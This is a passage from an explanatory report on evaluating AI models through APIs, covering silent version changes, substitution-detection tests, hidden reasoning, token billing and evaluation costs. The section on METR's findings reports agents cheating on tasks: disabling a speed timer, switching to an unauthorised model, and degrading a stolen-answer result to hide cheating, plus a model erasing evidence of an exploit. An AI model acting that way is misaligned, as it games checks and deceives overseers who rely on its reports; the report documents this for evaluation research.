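DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" in its API since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months, so two papers that report scores for "deepseek-chat" may describe different models. Google and Anthropic also reassign some model names to newer versions. Only two of the nine providers they studied published a central list of which snapshot each reassigned name referred to.

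The best-known study of how much two versions of a model can differ is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers first asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described as a complete reversal.

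But the test contained only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so a change in the default guess looked like a collapse in ability. In their view, neither version could tell primes from composites.

In a revised version of the paper, the researchers added 500 composite numbers. On this balanced test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about the level of guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, as the critics had said. But 84% is too high for guessing, so the critics were probably too harsh on the March version.

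The March and June versions of GPT-4 differed mainly in how they responded to an instruction to reason step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four characters, usually just its answer. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. The June version had stopped following an instruction that helped, but this doesn't show that it had lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

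OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, so the study did not detect a silent update. Its results show how a score can change when a provider switches a model name from one snapshot to the next.

### Meta's unreleased Llama 4

A model's name can also refer to a version that the public can't get. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for the Maverick model on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. That put Maverick in second place. Meta said the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", but it released a different version to the public.

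In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its policies and added the released version to the ranking. That version finished below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A user on X put it in 32nd place.

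Some of the experimental version's advantage came from the length and formatting of its answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the version fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for both. According to AiNews, Meta replied that it had experimented with a "chat optimized version" that also performed well on the ranking. Meta did not completely hide the difference, since the label had included the word "experimental" from the start, but many readers would have expected a score for Llama 4 Maverick to describe the model they could download.

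### Fixed versions with changing surroundings

The quality of a model's answers can fall even when nobody means to change anything. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that served its models (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

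| Fault | Models affected | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| Misconfigured servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25–28 for Opus, August 25–September 2 for Sonnet |
| A compiler bug disrupted the selection of the likeliest next tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made them hard to identify. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dated one Sonnet 4 fault from August 5 to September 4. The company also said that it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand.

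A benchmark run during those weeks could have produced a misleading score even though the model name stayed the same. If 16% of the requests had reached faulty servers and the model had scored 20 points lower on those requests, the overall score would have fallen by about three points, which an evaluator could easily attribute to chance.

The software around a model can have the same effect. In spring 2026, three changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, perform worse, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4. Later that month it introduced a bug that made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions. In April it added an instruction to keep answers short, and one internal evaluation later showed that this lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic had undone all three changes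 by April 20.

The problems did not affect the API, so researchers who tested Claude with their own scaffold would have seen no difference. Those who used Claude Code might have blamed the model for the problems. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce them at first, so an outsider running an occasional benchmark would have had little chance of explaining them.

### What providers disclose after release

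In *Silent Updates* (August 2026), Abraham and Bucknall examined whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the model that the API serves. They used public documents and ordinary API access to score the nine providers whose benchmarking terms they also examined, along with seven hosts: Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

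The scorecard had 29 questions about version names, release notes, chatbots, retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. The nine providers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest with 23, followed by Cohere with 22 and Anthropic with 20. Meta scored lowest with 8.

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
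| Publishes release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a way to request one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Points out safety-related changes in release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated for safety | 1 of 9, partially |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
| Says which dated version its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |

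*Source: Abraham and Bucknall. Two providers had no comparable chatbot.*

Release notes covered new models and prices much better than changes to existing models. Only three or four providers documented changes in a version's behavior (the paper gives both numbers).

Even a long safety report may not identify which model version was tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't say which dated version produced which result. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to a released version, because it said it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous abilities were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

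Better disclosure is technically possible. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to state the numerical precision of the models it hosts. Replicate identifies each hosted version by a content hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if the files change. An evaluator can record the hash and request that version later, but must still trust Replicate to run it.

Abraham and Bucknall recommend that three kinds of event should oblige a provider to act:

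- If a change moves benchmark or refusal scores past a set threshold, or adds a dangerous ability, the provider should repeat the full safety evaluation.
- If replies to a fixed set of prompts drift past a threshold, the provider should update its documentation.
- If the provider changes a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing, it should record the change publicly within a fixed period.

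They also want a safe harbor for good-faith benchmarking, which Cohere bans even though it came second on the scorecard.

The rule about components would be the easiest to apply, because a company knows when it has edited a filter. It would not have revealed Anthropic's 2025 faults, because nobody had noticed introducing them. Regular checks for drift might have revealed them, but the proposal's thresholds are only illustrations. A company could also keep its model's replies to the known test prompts stable while other behavior changed. To prevent this, Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones.

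The scorecard measures what companies disclose, not how often they change their models, so a low score is not evidence of secret changes. Detecting those changes takes a different method.

### How to detect a change from outside

Comparing two replies to the same prompt proves little about whether they came from the same model version, because models normally vary their wording. Even with the randomness turned off, small differences in hardware and software can change the text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several APIs and to their own copies of the same open models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

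Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole sets of replies. Their method is a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and settings, and collect several replies to each prompt from a reference. For an open-weight model, the reference can be the evaluator's own copy. For a closed model, it has to be the same API at an earlier date.
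2. Send the same prompts to the API under test, with the same settings.
3. Measure the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Average this within the reference set (R), within the new set (N) and between the two sets (B). The distance between the sets is R + N − 2B.
4. Mix all the replies together, divide them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
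5. Find the share of random divisions that gave a distance at least as large as the real one. If it is below a chosen limit, such as 5%, report a change.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to name a color five times, and it answers "blue" every time. A month later it answers "green" four times and "blue" once. All the old replies match each other, so R is 1. Of the ten possible pairs of new replies, six match, so N is 0.6. Of the 25 pairs of an old and a new reply, five match, so B is 0.2. The distance is R + N − 2B = 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2.

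There are 252 ways to divide the ten replies into two sets of five. Only 12 put all four "green" replies in the same set, and no other division gives a distance as large as 1.2, so the share is 12/252, or 4.8%. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would report a change, but one who accepts only 1% would need more replies.

The right limit on the false alarm rate depends on how often the test runs. An evaluator who tests an unchanged model every day with a 5% limit should expect about 18 false alarms a year. A 1% limit would cut that to about four, but the test would miss more real changes.

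Gao and colleagues typically used 25 prompts with ten replies to each, or 250 replies per set, and cut off each reply at 50 tokens. With false alarms limited to 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test almost always detected when one model replaced another, except within the Llama family, where it detected 75% of swaps between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

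*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs far fewer tokens. It minimizes the randomness in the model's replies and uses short prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to come first. Even a tiny change to the model can make one of those words disappear from the replies. The method finds such prompts by trying random ones three times each and keeping those that get different replies. It then collects 50 replies to each as a reference.

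Small samples can still suggest that a model has changed when it hasn't. If a model is equally likely to reply with either of two words, three new replies will all be the same a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). With ten replies, this happens only 0.2% of the time. The researchers used only three replies but averaged the results over up to five prompts, and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

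### What audits of live services have found

Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each service with Meta's published weights at two common levels of precision, and a service failed only if it differed from both. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven services failed. Perplexity failed every test, Amazon failed several, and Together AI and Azure passed them all. Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI, though the paper says he did the work in his Stanford role and that no provider saw the results before publication.

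A service can fail the test without giving worse answers. On a set of coding problems, the distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. But some deviations were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 was.

Other audits looked for changes over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used log-probabilities to check 189 model services hourly for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, and none affected OpenAI's 19 services. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

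The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so many of these changes may have been harmless. The method based on tied words found eight lasting changes among 53 services in 23 days, and at least one was a change of model. Together AI's public release notes confirmed that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

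Unofficial resellers are riskier. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes 17 services that sell access to well-known models and reports a direct audit of 24 of their endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests. Some endpoints produced the fingerprint of a different model from the one advertised. Evaluators who live where they can't buy directly from a developer may be especially tempted to use such services.

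### What the tests can miss

A provider could deceive evaluators by using a compressed copy of the model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the replies came from such a copy, the test raised an alarm about as often as it did when every reply came from the genuine model. The provider could therefore save some money on those requests with little risk of getting caught. It could also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

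Partial changes can also be accidental. Anthropic's routing fault affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, so the same test might have missed it unless the faulty replies differed more from normal ones than a compressed model's replies do.

Honest providers can also fail the test, since they may use different software or add default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish them from providers that answer some requests with a different model. Differences in software or instructions tend to shift all the replies a little, while partial substitution adds a few that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. In tests on real services and artificial mixtures, looking for those unusual replies detected low rates of substitution while limiting false alarms.

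*KBF* (2026) reports even stronger results for comparing a reseller with the developer's official API. Its method, which uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint, caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. Sixteen checks are too few to establish that false alarms are rare, because a method with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still raise none about one time in twenty.

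All these tests need a trusted reference. When an evaluator buys access to a closed model from its developer, the only reference is the developer's own API. A test can then show, for example, that the model has changed since March, but not that the March version was the one described in the developer's safety report.

Stronger proof would need the provider's help. Cai and colleagues recommend that providers run models in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that can certify which software and weights it is using. In their trial with a small Llama model, this reduced total output by less than 3% when the system was handling 64 requests at once. Evaluators would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the model's provider.

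### Retired models

Retirement dates vary between companies that offer the same model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon listed it until September 10. Cohere retired a version of its Command R model in September 2025, eleven months before Amazon's date. Evaluators can repeat an old test through a host that still offers the model, but the host's filters or settings may differ from the developer's.

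An old model name may also keep working after the provider has retired the model. Groq automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones, and Together AI did the same with Mistral models. Someone who reruns an old test could therefore see no error message and mistake the difference between two models for a problem with the original result.

Retiring a model version can prevent researchers from running new tests on it. In the dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers, Chen and colleagues could add composite numbers to their test because OpenAI still offered both the March and June versions. If OpenAI had already withdrawn the March version, critics could have reanalyzed the published replies, but nobody could have tested that version on composite numbers. Part of Gao and colleagues' audit can no longer be repeated, because in August 2024 Anyscale shut down the services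 they had tested. Others can still reanalyze the million model replies that the researchers published.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring back a retired model to check a disputed result, but the promise does not include access for outsiders.

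## Missing log-probabilities and hidden reasoning

The APIs for most leading models now return only the final answer, a count of the tokens used and at most a summary of the reasoning. Evaluators don't get the log-probabilities the model assigned to tokens or the full text of its reasoning.

### What log-probabilities show

Suppose a test asks which planet has the shortest day and offers four answers, labeled A to D. A model gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one, partly at random. If the API returns log-probabilities, a single request can show how likely the model was to answer with each letter.

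| Option | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A. Mars | −3.00 | 5% |
| B. Jupiter (correct) | −0.51 | 60% |
| C. Venus | −1.39 | 25% |
| D. Earth | −2.30 | 10% |

*Invented figures. The probability is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the log-probability.*

An evaluator can score the question by the model's most probable option, which here is the right one. The result doesn't depend on luck, or on whether a program can find the letter in a long reply. An evaluator who scored a single reply would mark this question wrong four times in ten. On 100 questions like this one, the first method would give a score of 100% and the second about 60%, so readers need to know which method the evaluator used.

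Evaluators can also use log-probabilities to check whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives with 60% probability are right about 60% of the time. They group the answers by probability and compare each group's average probability with the share that were correct. If the model gave 100 answers a probability of about 60% and only 45 were right, it was overconfident by about 15 points. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

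Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token. If a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%, the perplexity would be about 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time.

Perplexity can also help detect memorized test questions. If a model predicts the exact wording of published questions much better than paraphrases of them, it may have seen the questions in training. A gap on one question is weak evidence, because the published wording may be more natural than the paraphrase, but a consistent gap across hundreds of questions is harder to explain that way.

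Both perplexity and this memorization test need log-probabilities for text the evaluator supplies. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* offers them only for tokens the model writes, so evaluators can't run either test through that interface even on models that return log-probabilities.

### Asking many times instead

The simplest substitute for log-probabilities on a multiple-choice question is to ask the model for the letter of its answer. This is enough to measure accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the model was nearly certain or almost guessing. To estimate that, an evaluator has to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

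The number of replies needed to estimate a probability is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E², where p is the true probability, E is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a probability of 0.5 and a margin of 5 points, the evaluator needs 385 replies to approximate a value that one set of log-probabilities would have given exactly. At the same margin, a probability of 0.9 takes 139 replies.

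| Replies per question | Margin of error at p = 0.5 | Cost for all 198 GPQA Diamond questions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24.5 points | $630 |
| 100 | 9.8 points | $4,000 |
| 385 | 5 points | $15,000 |
| 9,604 | 1 point | $380,000 |

*Costs assume Claude Fable 5.2 at its list price and 5,000 output tokens per reply, as in the earlier example.*

An evaluator who wants only the average score needs far fewer replies, because the errors on different questions partly cancel out. Even if the model had a 50% chance of getting each question right, sixteen passes through GPQA Diamond would measure its average to within about 1.7 points. The cost of repeated sampling matters more for measuring calibration and rare behavior. If a model gives no harmful reply in 385 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%, or 8,000 harmful replies per million requests. Log-probabilities could reveal a one-word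 reply with a probability of one in 10,000 even if it never appeared in the sample.

Evaluators also have less control over sampling than they used to. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the newest Claude models don't allow changes to the temperature, and by default they discard the least likely next tokens, roughly the last 1% of the probability. Repeated sampling therefore can't be used to estimate those tokens' probabilities. One advantage of the fixed temperature is that two evaluators can no longer get different scores because they chose different temperatures.

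Another substitute is to ask the model to state its confidence. This adds only a few tokens, but the stated number need not match the model's behavior. In the planet example, the model could state 95% confidence in Jupiter and still answer Venus a quarter of the time. Evaluators can check stated confidence against the correct answers, but that measures how well the model reports its confidence, not the probabilities it uses to generate answers.

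An evaluator can check for memorized questions by giving the model the first half of a question and prompting it to continue. An exact continuation is good evidence of memorization, but a failure proves little because the model may have memorized the answer without being able to reproduce the question.

Log-probabilities would be less useful for reasoning models even if providers returned them. A reasoning model has usually chosen its answer before it writes the answer letter, so that letter may have a probability near 100%. Much of the uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning the model follows, and measuring that requires repeated runs.

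### What the main APIs return

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have turned reasoning off. Reasoning can't be turned off in several of the company's best models.

| Model | Log-probabilities | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Hidden, with a summary on request |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reasoning on | None | Hidden, with a summary on request |
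| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | Up to 20 candidates per token | None to return |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | None | Hidden, with a summary on request |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | Summary by default when reasoning is on |
| Open-weight model on the evaluator's own computer | Every possible token | In full |

*Sources: OpenAI, October and November 2026; Anthropic, November 2026.*

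Google's Gemini also showed users only a summary of its reasoning in August 2025, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025).

Outsiders could once see more of models' reasoning and log-probabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned only a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). The newest Claude models return the summary only if the customer asks for it. OpenAI has also been retiring older models that returned log-probabilities, and scheduled GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

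Log-probabilities can also go missing without an error message. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets customers use Claude with software written for OpenAI's API. The service ignores requests for log-probabilities and returns an empty field. In the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, an OpenAI customer who used log-probabilities to measure confidence found that they disappeared when the model had to follow a fixed answer format. In other cases, OpenAI does return an error, such as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models," quoted in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* Evaluators' programs should therefore check that log-probabilities were returned before using them in calculations.

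### Why providers withhold them

Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, as mentioned earlier. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Carlini and colleagues.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for competitors to train copies, which is also the purpose of the clauses against distillation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that some distillation campaigns use thousands of fake accounts and that reasoning is an especially valuable target. The company also argues that copying is a safety risk, because a copy can gain the original's abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

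These are good reasons to withhold the full reasoning from anonymous customers, who could resell it or train on it, but weaker reasons to withhold it from a known evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies give such evaluators a special API that would allow some deeper methods of analysis without sharing the weights.

### Paying for tokens nobody can count

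Providers bill hidden reasoning at the same rate as visible output. OpenAI says its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one problem, so reasoning can easily make up most of an evaluator's bill. Evaluators can count the tokens in the answer but have to accept the provider's count of reasoning tokens. They can't use the reasoning summary to check that count, because the summary differs in length from the reasoning itself.

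If a model reaches the length limit while it is still reasoning, OpenAI charges the evaluator for the reasoning but returns no visible text. The company recommends initially leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output.

In July 2026 the operator of ChessBench, a benchmark in which language models play chess, reported on OpenAI's forum that output token counts far exceeded the sum of visible and reasoning tokens. Each request asked for a single move, so the visible answers were about four tokens long. In the worst case, described in the thread *Gpt-5.6*, the API reported 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens in total, and OpenAI billed for the total. Over two days, the operator paid about $320 for GPT-5.6 output that should have cost about $36.

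The operator and another customer worked out a likely cause. GPT-5.6 returned its reasoning in blocks, and the billing system seemed to add the running total again at the end of each block. For R reasoning tokens in k blocks, the reported total was roughly R × (k + 3) / 2 plus the visible answer. For one test with 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven blocks, the formula predicts 18,120 tokens before the answer, and the API reported 18,124. Because longer reasoning also meant more blocks, doubling its length roughly quadrupled the bill.

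Timing supported the complaint, since the worst request would have had to produce about 2,000 tokens a second for nearly four minutes if the billed tokens had been real. The smaller count implied 60 to 92 tokens a second across all the operator's GPT-5.6 requests. A third customer sent similar requests to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with a limit of 4,096 tokens. OpenAI recorded 4,096 output tokens for GPT-5.5 and 18,586 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

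A member of OpenAI's staff passed the report to a specialist team but had not posted an explanation when the discussion ended. The discrepancy looks like an accounting error, since a company that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to return two contradictory figures. But customers noticed it only because the figures disagreed. If the API had returned a single inflated count, they would have had little evidence except the timing. Anyone who used the billed figures to compare models would have concluded that GPT-5.6 was far more expensive to run than it should have been.

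### Auditing hidden token counts

Researchers have proposed several ways to check hidden token counts without publishing the reasoning. *CoIn* (2025) describes a system that lets a trusted outside auditor do this. The system turns the hidden tokens into numerical fingerprints and combines them in a hash tree, a structure of short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The auditor uses the tree to check the number of tokens. A second check compares the meaning of the hidden text with the rest of the exchange to detect whether the provider has padded the reasoning with filler. In experiments, the system detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. It needs data that only the provider has, so an evaluator can't use it without the provider's cooperation.

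A customer can try to estimate the token count instead. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) recommends asking whether the reported number is reasonable for a given question and answer. Such an estimate might reveal that a provider had billed 400,000 tokens for a chess move, but it would probably miss an overcharge of 10%, because the same model can use very different amounts of reasoning on similar questions. Even an accurate count doesn't guarantee a fair price. A provider paid by the token could make its model reason for longer than necessary, and publishing the reasoning wouldn't prevent that.

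*Token Inflation* (2026) tested three recent auditing systems against a dishonest provider and found that the provider could fool all three. One of them, PALACE, predicts how many reasoning tokens a request should have needed. The provider could raise that prediction by rewriting its answers or by corrupting the data it supplied to train the predictor. The paper argues that all three systems rely on evidence that usually accompanies real computation but doesn't prove that the computation happened. Stronger proof would have to link the token count to the computation. The certified hardware proposed for checking which model is running might also be able to do this.

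This research suggests that outsiders would have trouble proving that a major provider was inflating its counts on purpose, but none of it shows that one is.

### What a summary can leave out

When a model answers a hard question correctly, evaluators want to know whether it worked out the answer or remembered it. The full reasoning would often show this. A summary might too, and Anthropic says its summaries keep the key ideas, but a different model writes them and customers can't compare them with the original reasoning. An evaluator could test how faithfully a summarizing model describes an open-weight model's reasoning, but the result might not apply to Anthropic's summarizing model.

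Sometimes models return no reasoning summary. In the thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a reply confirmed that GPT-5.2 and two GPT-5.4 models were returning empty summaries at one setting. A reply in another thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, described occasional empty summaries as expected. OpenAI may also require an identity check before it provides summaries for its latest models.

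Another way to separate reasoning from memory is to turn the reasoning off and see how far the score falls. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists such tests on four benchmarks. Ordinary customers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. They can compare low and high effort settings, but the model may still reason at low effort.

Several recent Claude models may refuse requests meant to draw out their internal reasoning, and the API labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction". A test that asks the model to include every step of its thinking in its answer could trigger such refusals, and a scoring program that didn't check for the label would count them as wrong answers.

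Hidden reasoning matters most in safety tests. A model may behave well because it has recognized the test, and its reasoning is the most obvious place to check. Charnock and colleagues add that reasoning can help distinguish a model that can't do a dangerous task from one that is refusing or performing below its ability. These cases can look the same to someone who sees only the answer.

### What METR could see

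METR had access to models' full reasoning for its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. On a hard enough version of one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

An outsider could have caught much of this from the agents' actions. When asked to make a program run faster, one agent disabled the timer that measured the program's speed, which anyone reading the agent's code could have seen. The reasoning was more useful for showing intent. In another task, Opus 4.6 was told to use GPT-3.5 through an account that turned out to have no credit left, so it used a free model it found online. Its actions would show the switch but not whether it had misunderstood the task. Its reasoning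 showed that it knew the instructions called for GPT-3.5 and had noted that the scoring program checked only the outputs.

80,000 Hours also describes a model that obtained the answer key for its task, then made its answer worse because it reasoned that a perfect score might reveal its cheating. Someone who saw only the answer would probably have taken it for honest, imperfect work and recorded a false score. An ordinary customer might have learned of the cheating from a summary of the model's reasoning, but only if the summary included it.

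Even a model's full written reasoning can mislead evaluators, because it may omit what determines the model's behavior. METR ran experiments on how misleading written reasoning can be and collected examples from the companies. Anthropic has also examined a model's internal activity. In one case, a model facing a very hard cryptographic puzzle tried to trick the program that checked its answer, using an exploit designed to erase itself. As the model deleted the evidence, Anthropic detected internal signals it associates with strategic manipulation and avoiding detection. An evaluator would need white-box access to detect such signals, even if the company shared the full reasoning.

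## What an evaluation costs and how to estimate it

An evaluator can estimate most of the bill for a benchmark in advance from the number of tasks and the tokens each attempt will use. The estimate is easy for a multiple-choice test, where each question takes one request. It is harder for agents, because nobody knows beforehand how many steps an agent will take or how long it will reason.

### The formula

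The cost of one attempt at one task is:

*uncached input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price*

The cost of the whole evaluation is:

*tasks × repeats × cost of one attempt + grading + machines*

Output includes hidden reasoning. Grading is the cost of the model or person that marks the answers, and machines are the computers an agent uses to run code or other software.

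Suppose an agent reads 1 million tokens per attempt, 80% of them cached, and writes 50,000.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | Assumed price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 200,000 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| Cached input | 800,000 | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| Output, including reasoning | 50,000 | $25.00 | $1.25 |
| One attempt | | | $2.65 |

At $2.65 per attempt, three attempts at each of 500 tasks would cost $3,975, excluding grading and machines. Output makes up less than 5% of the tokens but almost half the cost, so misjudging the length of the reasoning can make the estimate badly wrong.

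A single task can use a million input tokens because the agent resends the transcript at each step. If each step adds 2,150 tokens, an agent that takes 30 steps sends 2,150 × (1 + 2 + … + 30), or about 1 million tokens. One that takes 60 steps sends nearly four times as many. In theory, the provider could cache everything except the newest part of each request, or about 94% of the input in the 30-step case. The example assumes 80% because caches expire and some scaffolds rewrite earlier parts of the transcript.

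Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Change to the example | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| None | $3,975 |
| Twice as much output | $5,850 |
| No caching | $9,375 |
| Eight repeats instead of three | $10,600 |
| Twice as many steps (four times the input, twice the output) | $12,150 |

Some providers also charge extra to store text in the cache. If this added 25% to the price of the uncached input, the original run would cost $4,350.

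The choice of model affects the cost even more. The next table shows what the same token counts would cost with Claude Fable 5.2 and two older models. The older models' prices come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | One attempt | 1,500 attempts |
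|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $4.24 | $6,360 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $15.00 | $75.00 | $7.95 | $11,925 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.05 | $72 |

*Assumes that cached input costs a tenth of the ordinary input price. Prices: Anthropic, November 2026; Hugging Face, April 2026.*

Fable costs 88 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash here, but the two models would not use the same number of tokens in real runs. A weak model may stop early, which makes it cheaper still, or repeat the same steps until it reaches the step limit.

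### Estimating before the full run

Token counts are hard to predict, so evaluators should first run a small sample of tasks to measure them. In the original example, a pilot of 25 attempts would cost about $66. To estimate the full cost, evaluators should multiply the pilot's mean cost per attempt by the number of attempts planned. They should use the mean rather than the median because a few very long attempts can account for much of the bill.

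A pilot this small gives only a rough estimate. If the standard deviation of an attempt's cost is as large as the average, 25 attempts estimate the average to within about 39%, so with an estimate of $3,975, the actual cost could be between about $2,400 and $5,500. A spending limit on each attempt sets a firmer maximum for the run, $15,000 if the limit is $10, but a limit that is too low will stop agents that would have finished the task.

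The estimate also needs to include the cost of repeating attempts that break. Hugging Face reports that on two of the benchmarks in Kapoor and Stroebl's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, about 40% of runs hit errors in the test environment. Many of these errors may be harmless. But if an evaluator has to repeat 10% of attempts, and the repeats fail at the same rate, the bill rises by 11%. If 40% need repeating, it rises by 67%.

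Grading can cost more than running the test. In PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, an agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch, and another model marks its work against 8,316 criteria. Marking one paper costs about $66 with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, and about $830 with o1, a larger one. Marking all 20 with o1 would cost about $16,600, roughly twice the $8,000 API bill for the attempts.

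Other benchmarks need expensive machines. MLE-bench, also from OpenAI, gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics processor for each of 75 data science competitions. That is 1,800 processor hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour, whichever model is tested. The API bill for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, roughly doubled the total to $5,500.

A stolen API key can be expensive. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, thieves took one of METR's keys from an exposed server in March 2026 and used $600,000 worth of credits. Nobody noticed for weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free, but an evaluator that pays its own bills should set a spending cap on the account before a large run, and a lower one on each key if the provider allows it.

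### What published evaluations have cost

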